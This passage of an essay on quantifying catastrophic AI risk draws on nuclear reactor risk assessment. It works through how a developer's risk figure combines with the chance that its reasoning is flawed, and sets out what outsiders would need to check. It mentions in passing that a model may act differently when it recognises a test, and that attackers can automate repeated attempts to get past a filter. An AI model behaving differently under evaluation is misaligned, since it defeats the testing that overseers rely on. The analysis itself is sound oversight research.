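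However, splitting up the work can bring back the problem of the two pumps. Suppose there are five steps, and on average 10% of groups would complete each one. Multiplying these averages gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing all five. But the average would also be 10% if one group in ten were highly skilled and completed each step 90% of the time, while the others almost always failed. In that case, about 6% of all groups would complete all five. The assessors therefore need to estimate the chance of completing each step for groups that have already completed the earlier ones.

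### A claimed risk of 1 in 10,000

Suppose a developer says that its models have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. A reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and that the yearly risk would be 1% if it were. By the formula that Ord and colleagues used for the colliders, the total is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595

or about 6 in 10,000 per year. Five of the six come from the possibility of a flaw. If the developer did more tests and lowered its own figure to one in a million, the total would fall only to about 5 in 10,000. Reducing the chance of a flaw from 5% to 1% would bring it down to 2 in 10,000, and raising it to 20% would push it up to 21.

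| Input | What the developer controls | What an outsider would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 if the argument is sound | Which harms to include, which tests to run and report, how effective to assume the safeguards are | Hazards left out and why, all test runs, earlier drafts of the estimate, and whether the safeguards were switched on for every user |
| 5% chance of a flaw | How much of its own record it discloses | Past assurances compared with later incidents, searchable logs, and staff who can speak freely |
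| 1% yearly risk if it is flawed | How widely it uses the models, what they can reach, how quickly it can stop them | The model without its safeguards, a list of its permissions, and a shutdown drill that the developer did not schedule |

The developer has the most control over its own risk figure, which affects the total estimate least. Outsiders can more easily judge the chance that the reasoning behind that figure is flawed, because they can rely partly on the developer's record of past assurances. If a developer had given twenty similar assurances and later had to withdraw one for a serious error, 5% would be a reasonable starting point for that chance. Evaluators working inside the company could compile such a record, provided the evaluators chose which files to read.

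The 1% is the weakest input, as it was for the colliders. At 0.1% the total would be about 1.5 in 10,000, and at 10% it would be 51 in 10,000. No benchmark or log can show which value is right. But a developer can lower the true value by giving its models fewer permissions and making them easier to stop, and outsiders can check whether it has done so.

### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

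In 1982, analysts could combine eleven years of reactor reports because many of the same plants were still running. Even then, Basin and colleagues warned that old failure rates lose their relevance once engineers alter the equipment. Anthropic published eight verdicts on its models in the year to September 2026, so it would probably replace a model before analysts had gathered enough near misses to estimate that model's risk.

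An engineer can also divide a power plant into pumps, valves and switches with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues note that nobody can yet divide a modern AI model into such parts, and that the model may develop ways to fail that its designers never considered. They compare assessing an AI model to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

An AI model, unlike a pump, may behave differently when it is being tested. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests, a tester can normally rule out a failure rate above about 3 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, but only if the model behaves the same way in use. If it can recognise tests and acts differently in them, another 100,000 clean results would add very little evidence about how often it fails in use.

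Deliberate misuse also changes how risk has to be calculated, because attackers, unlike reactor faults, search for the weakest safeguard. If a trick gets past a filter once in 10,000 attempts on average, someone who can automate 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The failure rate then depends on how much effort attackers make, which the developer doesn't know. Koessler and colleagues add that governments have the intelligence about attackers while companies know what the models can do, so neither can make a good estimate alone.

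AI is in some ways easier to study than reactors. There is little data on AI accidents, but developers keep logs far more detailed than a reactor operator's report, and they can replay an incident, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Investigators could not rerun the Three Mile Island accident from the moment the valve stuck. Near-miss analysis may therefore suit AI better than fault trees do, if developers share their incidents and someone independent decides which ones to count.

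### The case against giving numbers

Stephen Hanauer, who had called General Electric's shutdown figure nonsense, wrote in a 1975 memo that "you can make probabilistic numbers prove anything". The history of reactor estimates supports him, starting with WASH-740's one in a million. Koessler and colleagues accept that AI risk estimates are not yet reliable, since there are few incidents, the models are poorly understood, and there may be dangers no one has thought of. A regulator might also relax because a doubtful estimate was below the limit.

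Describing a risk in words still involves guessing its size. A company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it has written the level down. INPO could explain why it thought the 1982 figure was thirty times too high, but nobody can dispute "very low" that precisely. People can also keep quoting numbers after an organisation gives up the calculation, as NASA's managers did after Apollo.

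Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers would estimate risks and use numerical limits to help set their capability thresholds, but for now no release would depend on the estimate alone. Crossing a limit might instead oblige the company to inform its board or a regulator, or to bring in outside testers. This would make a low estimate less valuable to the company, which would reduce the pressure to produce one. But it would also let a developer with an alarming estimate carry on after sending a notice, unless the board or regulator had the power to refuse.
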